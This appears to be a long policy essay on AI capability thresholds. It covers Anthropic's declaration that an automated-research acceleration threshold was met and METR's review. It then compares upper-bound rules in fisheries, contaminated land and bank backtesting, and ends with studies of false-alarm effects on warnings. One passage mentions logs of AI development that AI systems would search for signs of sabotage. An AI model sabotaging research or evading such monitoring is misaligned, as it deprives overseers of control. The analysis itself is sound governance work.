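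The two statements are compatible because the system card was about one model and the filing was about the company's direction. The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to reach the threshold before any existing model does, without first measuring a doubled pace.

Anthropic changed its assessment from "may imminently meet" to "met" within about a week, and METR published its findings in between. The timing suggests outside scrutiny may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic cited its own expectations as the reason.

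### What followed from meeting it

Anthropic did not have to pause when it met the threshold. Under its policy, a model is "highly capable" if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold. When a Risk Report covers such a model and omits information a safety researcher would consider important, Anthropic must get a full external review. At least one outside reviewer must see each section, with only the redactions the law or the company's legal rights require. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

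A system card that puts Mythos 5.2 below the threshold means the model does not count as highly capable in this sense. The compulsory review may therefore have to wait for a later model, even though the company has declared the threshold met. METR had already reviewed the August report's section on automated research, so the delay could matter little in practice. A less cooperative company could use the same gap to postpone the review after declaring a threshold met.

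The policy also lists work Anthropic plans to do at this level, including ambitious security research and a complete log of important AI development activities, which AI systems would search for signs of sabotage or misuse. The company also plans to test its models' behavior systematically and make its internal attempts to break its safeguards more effective.

The demanding requirements are only industry-wide recommendations. A developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that no insider, including the chief executive, could do so.

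Anthropic makes a firmer promise to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead. The promise also covers a highly capable model that the company will soon have, so the November declaration could trigger it. Uncertainty about AI capabilities can bring the threshold forward. But if Anthropic can't tell how close its competitors are, the condition of a clear lead is not met, and the threshold's most serious consequence, the duty to delay, does not apply.

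A similar commitment applies if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would then have to match their safety measures, delaying its work if necessary, but only if it had strong evidence of what they were doing.

### What the two rules would have advised

Under the central rule, Anthropic would have waited in August because its private central estimate was below 2. Its belief that the figure was probably too high strengthened the case for waiting. It would have escalated under the upper-bound rule, since almost any realistic band around an estimate of 1.97 would have reached the threshold. If that estimate were 1.5% too low, the true value would be 2.

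METR's interval gives only a rough idea of how wide the band was in August, because it includes models that became available inside the company after July 15. Its upper end, 2.8, is 1.47 times the central estimate of 1.9. With a band of that relative width, the upper bound reaches 2 when the central estimate is only 1.36. In late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz notes. A company following the upper-bound rule could therefore have escalated on that public figure alone.

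In November, the result under the central rule was unclear. METR's overall judgment was about 2, which would trigger the rule, but the main analysis gave 1.9, which would not. With other companies' models included, the estimate was 1.4. Under the upper-bound rule, Anthropic would have had to escalate based on either the main analysis or the overall judgment. If the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95% confidence interval and the upper side follows a lognormal curve, the main analysis implies about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2.

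A declaration that leads mainly to an external review and better record-keeping is far less disruptive than a pause, so the cost-loss model supports making it even when the probability that the threshold has been met is low. On that reasoning, Anthropic should have made the declaration in August, when it already considered a doubling plausible. The argument is weaker if the declaration could oblige the company to delay its models. Separate triggers for review and for delay would avoid this conflict, and Anthropic's policy acknowledges that earlier thresholds with milder consequences may be sensible.

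### Was Anthropic's handling reasonable?

Anthropic gave METR the private report and a large amount of internal data, and METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. METR published a finding that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in July. Few companies have let outsiders examine such a claim so closely. METR also agreed that the risk from the July models was low, so the delay in declaring the threshold crossed did not expose the public to a known danger.

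The company can also point out that it acted on expectations rather than waiting for proof. It declared the threshold met a day after concluding that its newest model fell short. If the rule had required an observed doubling, the company could still be debating whether 1.9 was close enough to 2.

A weakness of the August report is that it conveyed less uncertainty than Anthropic had expressed in private. "Not yet by a factor of 2" described the central estimate correctly but omitted the company's view that the acceleration might already be above 2. Someone using the report to decide whether to prepare would have needed that information most. An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

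The delay made the omission more serious. METR published its review 113 days after the date the August report covered. In the worked example, the time horizon would have grown 1.9-fold in that period if it doubled every four months, or 3.6-fold if it doubled every two. By the time outsiders learned that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by July, Anthropic had already improved on the models they were judging.

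Measures of past progress also lag behind a change of pace. Suppose the doubling time in the worked example fell from four months to two half a year ago. Over the past twelve months, the time horizon would have doubled four and a half times instead of the usual three. The yearly acceleration would be only 1.5, and would not reach 2 for another six months. METR reduced this problem by looking for a change after October 2025 and by including unreleased models. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

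More direct signs of change in the company's research are harder to interpret. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra noted that this was close to the tenfold increase in labor that doubling the pace might require. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Such polls could be a reason for the company to look more closely, but could not show on their own that the pace had doubled.

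Mowshowitz doubts more broadly that companies treat their thresholds as binding. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. Anthropic did revise this threshold a week before the date its August report covered, but its published reason was to exclude steady or slowing progress. Mowshowitz considered the new wording acceptable, though harder to understand. There is no sign that the revision changed the August result.

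Redactions are a more difficult problem. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. That concern is legitimate, since publishing a faster way to build AI could bring forward the danger the threshold is meant to detect. METR still thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgment much more than was ideal.

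The material METR saw included forecasts of a future model's results, which outsiders can't examine. Anthropic could withhold these in August with less damage to its case, because its claim then was about the present and people could partly compare it with released models. In November, Anthropic justified its declaration by what it expected from models that did not yet exist, so the forecasts became the main evidence. But it published neither the probability it gave to a doubling nor the date by which it expected one. Those two numbers would have revealed little about its methods and would have let outsiders check later whether the forecast was right.

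## How do other fields set rules on a bound?

Anthropic did not publish the probability behind its November declaration, but regulators of fishing, contaminated land and banking publish such figures because their rules depend on them. In all three fields, regulators start with an uncertain estimate and act on the cautious end of its range.

### Marine mammals and a simulated percentile

Fishing gear kills whales, dolphins and seals by accident. Since 1994, the US Marine Mammal Protection Act has required the government to calculate a limit on the deaths people cause in each stock, a group of animals that share an area and interbreed. The limit, potential biological removal (PBR), is the largest number of animals that people can remove each year while the stock still recovers to a healthy size or stays there:

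PBR = Nmin × ½Rmax × Fr

Nmin is a cautious estimate of the number of animals, and Rmax is the fastest yearly rate at which the stock could grow. The recovery factor Fr, between 0.1 and 1, lowers the limit for stocks in poor or unknown condition. *Guidelines for Preparing Stock Assessment Reports* (Bettridge, 2023) gives the National Marine Fisheries Service's default values. Rmax is 4% for whales and dolphins and 12% for seals and sea lions. Fr is 0.1 for endangered stocks and 0.5 for threatened stocks or those of unknown status.

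The service sets Nmin at the 20th percentile of the abundance estimate. The danger here is a small population, so the cautious end of the band is the lower one. For AI capabilities, the equivalent would be the 80th percentile, which in the worked example reached the threshold 1.2 months ago. If N is the survey's estimate and CV is its coefficient of variation, the standard error divided by the estimate, then

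Nmin = N / exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²)).

The 20th percentile of a bell curve lies 0.842 standard deviations below the middle, which explains the constant.

If a survey estimates a dolphin stock of unknown status at 10,000 animals, the limit on deaths depends on how precise the survey is. With a precise survey (a CV of 0.2), Nmin is 8,464 and the limit is 8,464 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 85 deaths a year. With an imprecise survey (a CV of 0.8), Nmin falls to 5,531 and the limit to 55. A rule based on the central estimate would allow 100 deaths in both cases. A more precise survey can therefore allow fishing boats about 30 more dolphin deaths a year, even if the estimate stays at 10,000.

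The biologist Paul Wade chose the 20th percentile by simulating the whole rule, as he describes in a preliminary report, Wade (1994), in *Managing Populations Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994*. A computer model let a population grow each year toward a maximum of 10,000. Every four years, a simulated survey counted the animals with a random error, and the formula turned the count into a limit. Simulated fisheries then killed roughly that many animals each year. Wade ran 1,000 of these 100-year simulations for each combination of settings.

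Punt, Siple and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robustness of potential biological removal to monitoring, environmental, and management uncertainties* that the final version of the study had two goals. A stock that started at 30% of the population its habitat can support needed a 95% chance of recovering to its most productive size within 100 years. A stock already at that size needed a 95% chance of being at or above it after 20 years.

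An earlier proposal had used the 2.5th percentile. Nearly all the simulated populations under that rule ended well above the target, so it would have restricted fishing more than the goal required. Wade found that even a limit based on the central estimate met the 100-year goal when surveys were precise. If they were imprecise, the limit for seals had to use the 20th percentile, while the 40th was enough for whales.

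The rule did not need a 95% bound to have a 95% chance of success, because if one survey overestimates the stock, the next can lower the limit before the population has shrunk very far.

Wade also ran trials with faulty data, including one where fisheries killed twice as many animals as the records showed and another where the survey counted twice as many animals as existed. The recovery factor of 0.5 is meant to meet the goals despite such errors. PBR therefore has separate safety margins for random survey error and for bias, and Wade tested them together. The AI company that combined a lower trigger with an upper bound, by contrast, counted the same uncertainty twice.

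### How well the mammal limit has worked

When deaths exceed the limit, the fisheries service brings together a take reduction team. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Interactions with Domestic Fisheries*, its members come from the fishing industry, universities, conservation groups and government, and they agree on a plan to bring deaths below PBR. Roman (2013), in *The Marine Mammal Protection Act at 40*, judged these plans largely successful at reducing deaths in fishing gear, but noted that some stocks at risk had no plan. An earlier audit by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that poor data made it hard to identify which stocks qualified for a team. The service had also failed to set up teams for many stocks that did qualify, even though the limit was based on a well-tested percentile.

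Later simulations have mostly supported the formula. *Conserving and Recovering Vulnerable Marine Species* modeled the wider system, including how officials sort fisheries by their impact, and found that sorting errors did not affect whether the system met the conservation goal. Punt and colleagues found that biased abundance estimates did much more damage. A percentile allows for random error around an estimate, but it can't correct an estimate that is consistently too high. They also found that a stock's chance of recovery falls if officials limit deaths in only one of two fisheries that kill its animals. Similarly, a strict trigger at one AI company would offer less protection if its competitors had none.

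The rule is weakest when there is no recent survey data. After about eight years without a survey, the service has to adjust Nmin for possible changes in the population. If it has no reliable basis for the adjustment, Nmin becomes unknown and the service can't calculate PBR. Bettridge notes that an unknown PBR is not the same as a PBR of zero.

A draft bill, *To amend the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972* (Begich, 2025), would make missing data matter more. It would remove the recovery factor, which would double the limit for a stock of unknown status. PBR would officially become "unknown" whenever survey data were inadequate, and a stock with an unknown PBR could no longer qualify for special attention on the grounds that too many animals were dying. *House panel debates overhaul of marine mammal law* (Cusick, 2025) reported that Begich called the draft "a first step".

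The Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Updating the Marine Mammal Protection Act* (2025) argues that using the minimum population size, a lower bound, restricts people unnecessarily and that managers should use the "best population size" instead. This is the argument for basing a rule on the central estimate. The agency is right that a limit on deaths can burden fishermen even where the stock is healthy. But in the dolphin example, its proposal would raise the limit from 55 deaths to 100 for the stock with the worst data, and more precise surveys would no longer earn anyone a higher limit.

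### Fisheries and an accepted probability of overfishing

US fishery managers openly choose how much risk of overfishing to accept. Scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, the catch above which too many fish are taken from a stock. Because the estimate is uncertain, managers choose a probability, P*, that the permitted catch will exceed the true limit. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* describes this as a transparent way to follow federal guidelines.

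If the uncertainty is lognormal with a standard deviation of σ on the logarithmic scale, then

permitted catch = estimated overfishing limit × exp(zσ),

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share P* of the area below it. For any P* under 50%, z is negative, so the permitted catch is below the estimate. The table gives the permitted catch, in tonnes, for an estimated limit of 1,000 tonnes.

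| Accepted probability of overfishing | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 881 | 776 |
| 30% | 769 | 592 |
| 20% | 657 | 431 |

At a probability of 50%, the catch stays at 1,000 tonnes however uncertain the estimate is. At any lower probability, greater uncertainty reduces the catch. A central rule for AI is like the 50% row, in that doubling the width of the band does not change when the rule fires.

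The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council separates the choice of risk from the science. The council sets the acceptable probability of overfishing (P*), and the control rule in MAFMC (2015) applies it to the scientists' estimate. The Gulf of Mexico council chooses P* with scientific advice, and its *Acceptable Biological Catch control rule* (2011) provides a table that ties the choice to the amount of information about the stock. At an AI company, the same executives may approve the capability estimate and decide how much risk to accept, so outsiders can't tell whether a decision to wait reflects reassuring evidence or a high tolerance for risk.

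The uncertainty used to set the buffer also needs to match the decision. On the US West Coast, researchers had estimated it from past fish stock sizes, but kpjohnson describes a newer method that calculates it from projections of stock size and overfishing limits. An AI company must likewise choose between its test's error today and the error of its six-month forecasts, which is usually larger.

Fisheries were slow to adopt such rules. Ralston (2011) wrote that few fishing authorities reduced their central estimates to allow for uncertainty, and gave two examples of such reductions from marine mammals. These were PBR and the International Whaling Commission's procedure for baleen whales, which sets the catch close to the 40th percentile of the calculated limits. The 40th percentile, like a P* of 40%, is much nearer the middle than the 5th percentile.

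Wiedenmann, Wilberg and colleagues (2016), in *An evaluation of acceptable biological catch (ABC) harvest control rules*, simulated a range of rules for setting catch limits in fisheries and found that those with a buffer for scientific uncertainty limited how often overfishing happened. Modest buffers were generally enough, though larger ones left more fish in the sea. These results depend on how well the simulations represent real stocks.

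P* measures how likely managers are to exceed the limit, but not by how much. With a P* of 40%, the chance that the permitted catch is more than twice the true limit is 5% if σ is 0.5 and 17% if σ is 1. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* makes the general point that P* alone does not describe all the risks. Similarly, two AI projections can give the same 5% chance of crossing a threshold while one has a much longer tail beyond it. A company that expects harm to grow with capability should want to know which of the two it has.

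### Contaminated land and the price of few samples

In a 1992 bulletin for Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous sites, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommended using the 95% upper confidence limit (UCL) to estimate a site's average contamination. Someone who lives or works on a site for years is exposed to roughly that average, which a few soil samples can easily underestimate. If assessors repeated the sampling many times, the UCL would fall below the true average only about one time in twenty. Poor sampling generally raises the UCL, which makes it expensive for the site's owner.

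For measurements that follow a bell curve,

UCL = x̄ + t × s/√n,

where x̄ is the average of the samples, s is their standard deviation and n is their number. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger for small samples, because they also give a poor estimate of s.

Suppose the soil samples average 80 milligrams of a pollutant per kilogram, with a standard deviation of 40, and the owner must clean up the site if the UCL exceeds 100. The table assumes that further sampling changes neither the average nor the standard deviation.

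| Samples | t | UCL (mg/kg) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.35 | 127 | Clean up |
| 8 | 1.89 | 107 | Clean up |
| 16 | 1.75 | 98 | No cleanup |
| 32 | 1.70 | 92 | No cleanup |

The owner needs 13 samples to get below 100. If sampling costs less than cleaning up, the owner has a good reason to take them. More samples could also show that the average is higher than it looked and that the cleanup is necessary. The regulator doesn't have to specify how many samples to take, because the formula gives the owner a reason to take enough.

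The percentile is a policy choice here too. The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's *Calculating Site Specific Average Exposure* uses a 90% limit. With ten samples, the site in the example would pass Oregon's test with a limit of 97 but fail the 95% test with a limit of 103.

EPA has kept the approach for decades but changed the calculation. Its *Calculating Upper Confidence Limits for Exposure Point Concentrations at Hazardous Waste Sites* (2002) added alternative methods. Connecticut's guidance includes an example of the effect of collecting more samples. EPA's long use of the approach suggests that regulators and owners find it workable, though it doesn't show how often the limits were right.

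The formula can fail when the samples miss the worst contamination. If a highly polluted patch covers 5% of the site, eight randomly placed samples have a 66% chance of missing it. The average and standard deviation will then be too low, and the UCL may make the site look safer than it is. An AI test suite has the same problem if it leaves out the kinds of tasks on which a model would be dangerous. Adding more tasks of the kinds it already has would narrow the band without making it more accurate.

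An AI company would also get a smaller reward for better measurement than a landowner does. Soil contamination changes slowly, so more samples remove most of the uncertainty. An AI projection also includes uncertainty about future growth. Suppose the factor of 3 in the worked example combines a factor of 2.5 from measuring today's model with an independent factor of 1.83 from growth. On the logarithmic scale, the squares of the two errors add up:

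(ln 2.5)² + (ln 1.83)² ≈ (ln 3)².

If better tests reduced the first factor to 1.5, the whole band would shrink to a factor of 2.07. The upper-bound rule would then have triggered escalation 2.2 months ago instead of 4.3. Even perfect tests would have delayed it only until 1.5 months ago, so testing alone would not have kept the company from having to escalate by now. Better testing could postpone an unnecessary escalation by up to 2.8 months, which may well be worth paying for.

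### Banks and the penalty for bounds that fail

Banks use models to estimate how much they could lose on trading in a day. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international rules under which a bank compares its results with a bound that losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Each loss above the bound counts as an exception. An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year.

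The rules sort the results into three zones. Green means the results suggest no problem with the model, red means the model almost certainly has one, and amber (called yellow in earlier versions) covers the uncertain cases in between. The Basel Committee links each zone to a multiplier, which supervisors apply to the bank's modeled risk to work out how much capital it needs to absorb losses. The last two columns of the table show how often an accurate model and a flawed one would land in each zone, based on the binomial distribution.

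| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | If the true rate is 1% | If the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% |

A bank has a reason to prefer low bounds, because they reduce the capital it has to hold. The multiplier counters this by raising the multiplied part of the requirement after too many exceptions. Compared with the green zone, the increase is 13% at the fifth exception and a third at the tenth. A bank can avoid exceptions by setting very high bounds, but then it needs more capital from the start, so it does best with bounds that are about right.

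The test can penalize an accurate model or pass an inaccurate one. The Basel Committee calculates that an accurate model will have exactly five exceptions in 6.7% of samples, which is enough for a penalty. A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions still has a 44% chance of a green result. Supervisors can ask for other evidence in the amber zone, and Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA) encourages banks to provide it, according to its *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*. In the original text, the Basel Committee presented the system as a balance between the limits of backtesting and the need for incentives.

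These probabilities also assume that exceptions are independent, but large losses tend to come close together in a financial crisis. A bank might have no exceptions for eleven months and ten in the twelfth, so the penalty would arrive when it was already losing money. Backtesting is better at finding a model that is regularly too optimistic than at predicting a sudden change in the market.

### Which parts would work for AI?

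An AI company can copy Wade's method before it has a record of its own. It would first choose a goal, such as a 95% chance that safeguards are ready before a crossing. It would then simulate the process, including measurement errors, the time between checks and the time needed to build safeguards, and look for the percentile that meets the goal.

A company may need to use a percentile higher than the 95th. In the worked example, suppose the safeguards take six months to build. With continuous checking, the upper-bound rule would leave a 5% chance of finishing late. If the company checks only every three months, that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 19% by the time the rule fires, and would average about 11%. To bring the average back to 5%, the company would have to use roughly the 98th percentile. Wade's 95% goal allowed a percentile much closer to the middle because later surveys could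 correct earlier mistakes, whereas a company that starts building safeguards too late can't correct that mistake afterward.

The company could also run its own version of Wade's trials with faulty data. If the doubling time fell from four months to two on the day the upper-bound rule fired, the chance of finishing late would rise from 5% to 47%. To bring it back to 5%, the company would have to start six months earlier, or lower its trigger from 40 hours to 14.1, which is like applying a recovery factor of 0.35. Whether that margin is justified depends on how likely such a change is.

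Wade could set reasonable limits for the simulation because a whale population can grow by only a few percent a year. Nobody knows a comparable limit for AI progress. A company can test its rule against any acceleration it thinks of, but the percentile it chooses may be wrong if progress accelerates in a way it didn't consider.

Backtesting transfers less easily to AI because an AI company makes few projections. But the company could learn a lot from a single failure. Suppose its upper bound fails 5% of the time if its method is sound and 20% of the time if its method is poor, and the two start out equally likely. After one failure, the chance that the method is poor rises from 50% to 80%. After one success, it falls only to 46%. A rule for AI could reasonably require a wider band after the first failure, whereas Basel's penalties start at the fifth exception. With two projections a year,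 a company with a sound method would then be penalized undeservedly about once every ten years.

Such a failure need not be dangerous. If a company projects an upper bound of five hours and its next model reaches six, the bound has failed, although the model is still far below a 40-hour threshold. The company can then correct its method while mistakes do little harm. The record of these early bounds will be less useful near the threshold, where AI may be speeding up its own development.

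The greatest difference between these fields and AI is the size of the possible losses. A bank can survive ten bad trading days, and a dolphin stock can usually recover from a few years of too many deaths, so regulators can tolerate some failures and adjust their rules afterwards. A stolen AI model can't be recovered, so the marine mammal and fishery rules give little support for using an 80th or 60th percentile for AI, even though those percentiles work well in their own fields.

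## How many false alarms follow, and do people stop responding?

If a company's projections are well calibrated, 19 out of 20 alarms raised when the upper bound first reaches the threshold will be false. By comparison, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. Forecasters have long worried that people will stop listening to warnings.

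### Most false alarms are early

In the worked example, the upper-bound rule first fired 4.3 months ago. The table gives the chance, as of that day, of a crossing by various later dates, assuming the trend continues and the band keeps the same relative width.

| Months after the first alarm | Chance of a crossing by then |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5% |
| 9 | 19% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 15 | 75% |
| 18 | 93% |

Of 100 such alarms, 95 would count as false after six months. A year later, 88 of those 95 would have turned out to be early rather than false. If progress stalled, more of them would stay false.

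On the central path, the crossing comes 12.3 months after the first alarm. The look-ahead period ends after six months, so the company's records list the alarm as false for the next 6.3 months. The company most needs its safeguards during those months, and anyone who opposed building them can cite the false alarm.

The number of false alarms also depends on how the company counts them. Suppose it checks every quarter and treats each result above the threshold as a new alarm. On the central path, it would raise five alarms before the crossing, and the first three would be false. With monthly checks, it would raise thirteen, and seven would be false. The danger is the same in both cases, so a company that wants a meaningful false-alarm rate should count a continuing alarm only once.

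Someone also has to recheck each alarm after its six months are up, or an alarm that was only early will stay recorded as false. Some alarms, like the one over Claude Opus 4, may never be clearly labeled true or false.

### More indicators, more alarms

Suppose a company tracks biology, cybersecurity and automated research with several tests for each, ten indicators in all. All ten are well below their thresholds, but measurement error gives each a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter. (This 5% is separate from the 5% chance of a crossing that triggers the upper-bound rule.) If the errors are independent, the chance that no indicator gives a false alarm in a year is 0.95^40, or 13%, so the company has an 87% chance of at least one. With a single indicator, it would have a 19% chance.

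Errors in AI tests are unlikely to be independent. A better method of eliciting a model's abilities may raise its scores on every test at once, and several indicators may share the same tasks. The table shows how correlation between the ten indicators changes the result. The middle row assumes that the errors follow bell curves.

| Correlation between indicators | Chance of an alarm in a quarter | Chance of an alarm in a year | Average alarms a year | Average number going off together |
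|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 87% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 68% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5% | 19% | 2 | 10 |

Correlated errors don't change the average number of alarms, but they make the alarms cluster. If all ten indicators had identical errors, the board would hear nothing for about five years and then get ten alarms at once. The board might see that as overwhelming evidence, although all ten alarms would come from the same error.

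Errors can also persist from one quarter to the next. At a 15-hour threshold, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 would have set off the same doubtful alarm at every check until METR added more long tasks.

### When the response hides the danger

An AI company can change what its next model will be able to do, whereas a tornado warning has no effect on the tornado. Suppose a company escalates in 100 situations like today's in the worked example, where the chance of a crossing within six months is 30%. If the company did nothing more, 30 crossings would occur in that time. If it postpones enough training to delay half of them beyond the six months, only 15 will occur, and 85 of the escalations will count as false alarms. An auditor would conclude that the projections had overstated the risk by a factor of 2, although they were accurate when the company made them.

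This problem arises only if the response slows the growth of capabilities. Better security and stricter misuse filters reduce the harm a model can do but don't change its abilities, so the company can still observe whether the model crosses the threshold. The company should therefore judge each alarm by whether the model crossed the threshold, not by whether harm occurred. But people don't always judge warnings this way. After a cyclone in New Zealand in April 2026, The Spinoff (2026) observed that when the worst does not happen, people often take that as evidence that forecasters exaggerated the risk.

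A company can also use "we prevented it" to excuse any bad forecast. The claim is plausible if the company can name a training run that it postponed because of the alarm. If it changed nothing about its training, prevention can't explain why the predicted threshold crossing didn't happen.

### What false alarms do to people

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is the best-known treatment of the "cry-wolf effect". In his laboratory experiments, he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and found that they showed less fear at the next threat. In an earlier experiment, Hess and Breznitz made 96 people wait six minutes for a shock and used their heart rates to measure fear. The volunteers could do nothing to avoid the shock, so such experiments show how afraid people are but not whether they would act to protect themselves.

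Tornado warnings provide evidence about how people respond to false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after accounting for how strong and frequent the tornadoes were and how much warning people had. But they had no data on what people did when they heard a warning, and places with many false alarms may have more deaths for other reasons, such as weaker housing.

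In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 residents by telephone within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over three years. For every 10 percentage points higher the ratio was, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

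People seemed unaware of how many false alarms they had. About 65% of those who answered rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. A person's own estimate of the ratio did not predict whether they took action. It is hard to see how false alarms could change people's behavior without their noticing, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

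Lim and colleagues found nearly the opposite in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. Respondents estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, but it was about 87%. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had acted. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising by about 8% for every 10 percentage points in their estimate.

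### Why the tornado studies disagree

The surveys covered different ranges of false alarm ratios. About 30% of the people in the surveys by Lim and colleagues lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and the average ratio was close to the maximum. If people's response falls mostly as the ratio rises from 50% to 80%, a survey with so few people in that range could easily miss the drop.

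Acting on warnings may make people notice more false alarms. This could explain the positive link between perceived false alarms and response, even if noticing false alarms does not make people act. Someone who goes to the basement at every siren has reason to remember the wasted trips, while someone who ignores the siren may never learn whether a tornado came.

The findings also depend on what each study counts as a response. In a survey by Lim and colleagues, 58% of people said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. The same person can do both. After repeated false alarms from a dam's warning siren in the town of Carnation, one resident told Nautilus she would still panic if it sounded again, but would first wait and try to find out whether the danger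 was real. Another resident had driven to the evacuation site every time. A survey that asks people whether they take warnings seriously would miss the delay, which could be fatal below a failing dam.

The burden of responding probably explains some of the variation too. Sheltering from a tornado takes little time and costs almost nothing, and Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude when a warning proved false. But a burdensome response doesn't always put people off. Research cited in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) found that most people who evacuated unnecessarily from a hurricane would evacuate again, though other studies found that past false alarms had discouraged some residents from leaving.

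People may forgive a false alarm more easily if they know the reason for it. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning with no good basis, and a few of them thought forecasters had lied. The US weather service has no routine way of telling the public that a warning was false or why. But how people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they took protective action, so the survey doesn't show that better explanations would change behavior.

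Warning fatigue does not simply build up with each warning. *Warning Fatigue* (Mackie, 2013) studied people in bushfire-prone areas of Australia. According to Bushfire CRC's *Risk perception and warning fatigue*, fatigue made them pay less attention to warnings, but it was highest at the start of the fire season and fell as the season went on. If it had built up with each warning, it should have peaked at the end.

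*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked missed events, as well as false alarms, to lower trust in the weather service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond to the next warning. A company can't protect its credibility just by waiting for more certainty, because a late alarm would damage it too.

*False alarms and near misses* (2023), a short review by the UCL Warning Research Centre, concluded that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time, and that openness from the issuing agencies can limit the skepticism. The first conclusion seems a roughly fair summary of a divided literature. The tornado studies suggest that false alarms can weaken responses, but they don't identify a point at which people stop responding altogether.

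### Does stating the probability help?

Experiments, unlike surveys, can control the false-alarm rate. LeClerc and Joslyn did this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), using the road-gritting problem from the cost-loss model. Their 354 students managed an imaginary road company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt them on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

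A computerized adviser recommended salting at a different probability for each group, and some students also saw the probability. The table combines the adviser's record with the average expected cost of the students' decisions, which LeClerc gives in full.

| Adviser's trigger | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
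|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that students who got the most false alarms trusted the weather forecasts least and made the worst decisions. The effect was modest, and the researchers said false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

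Raising the trigger from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but missed four more freezes, and the small improvement in decisions could have been chance. Keeping the 20% trigger and showing students the probability along with the advice helped more. Students who saw only the advice had an average cost of $1,050. Following the advice every time would have reduced that to $920, and showing the probability closed almost half of the gap.

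US tornado forecasters have made a similar tradeoff. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now wait for stronger evidence before issuing a warning, which has reduced false alarms, but they also miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that he still saw merit in fewer false alarms.

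Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, also compared advice with probabilities. In each of 100 rounds, players either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied from round to round but averaged 50%, so without a forecast, players did best to pay if the cost was 25 and take the risk if it was 75. Plain recommendations were better than probabilities at keeping players on that default choice but worse at persuading them to depart from it, partly because players lost faith in recommendations that had turned out wrong. Giving both kept most of the benefits of each, but explaining how the advice worked was a poor substitute for stating the probability.

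These results seem to support telling a board "the chance of a crossing is 5%, and we recommend escalating". But a low number can discourage action. In earlier road-salting experiments with a penalty of $6,000, salting was worthwhile once the chance of a freeze reached 17%. LeClerc reports that when the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast.

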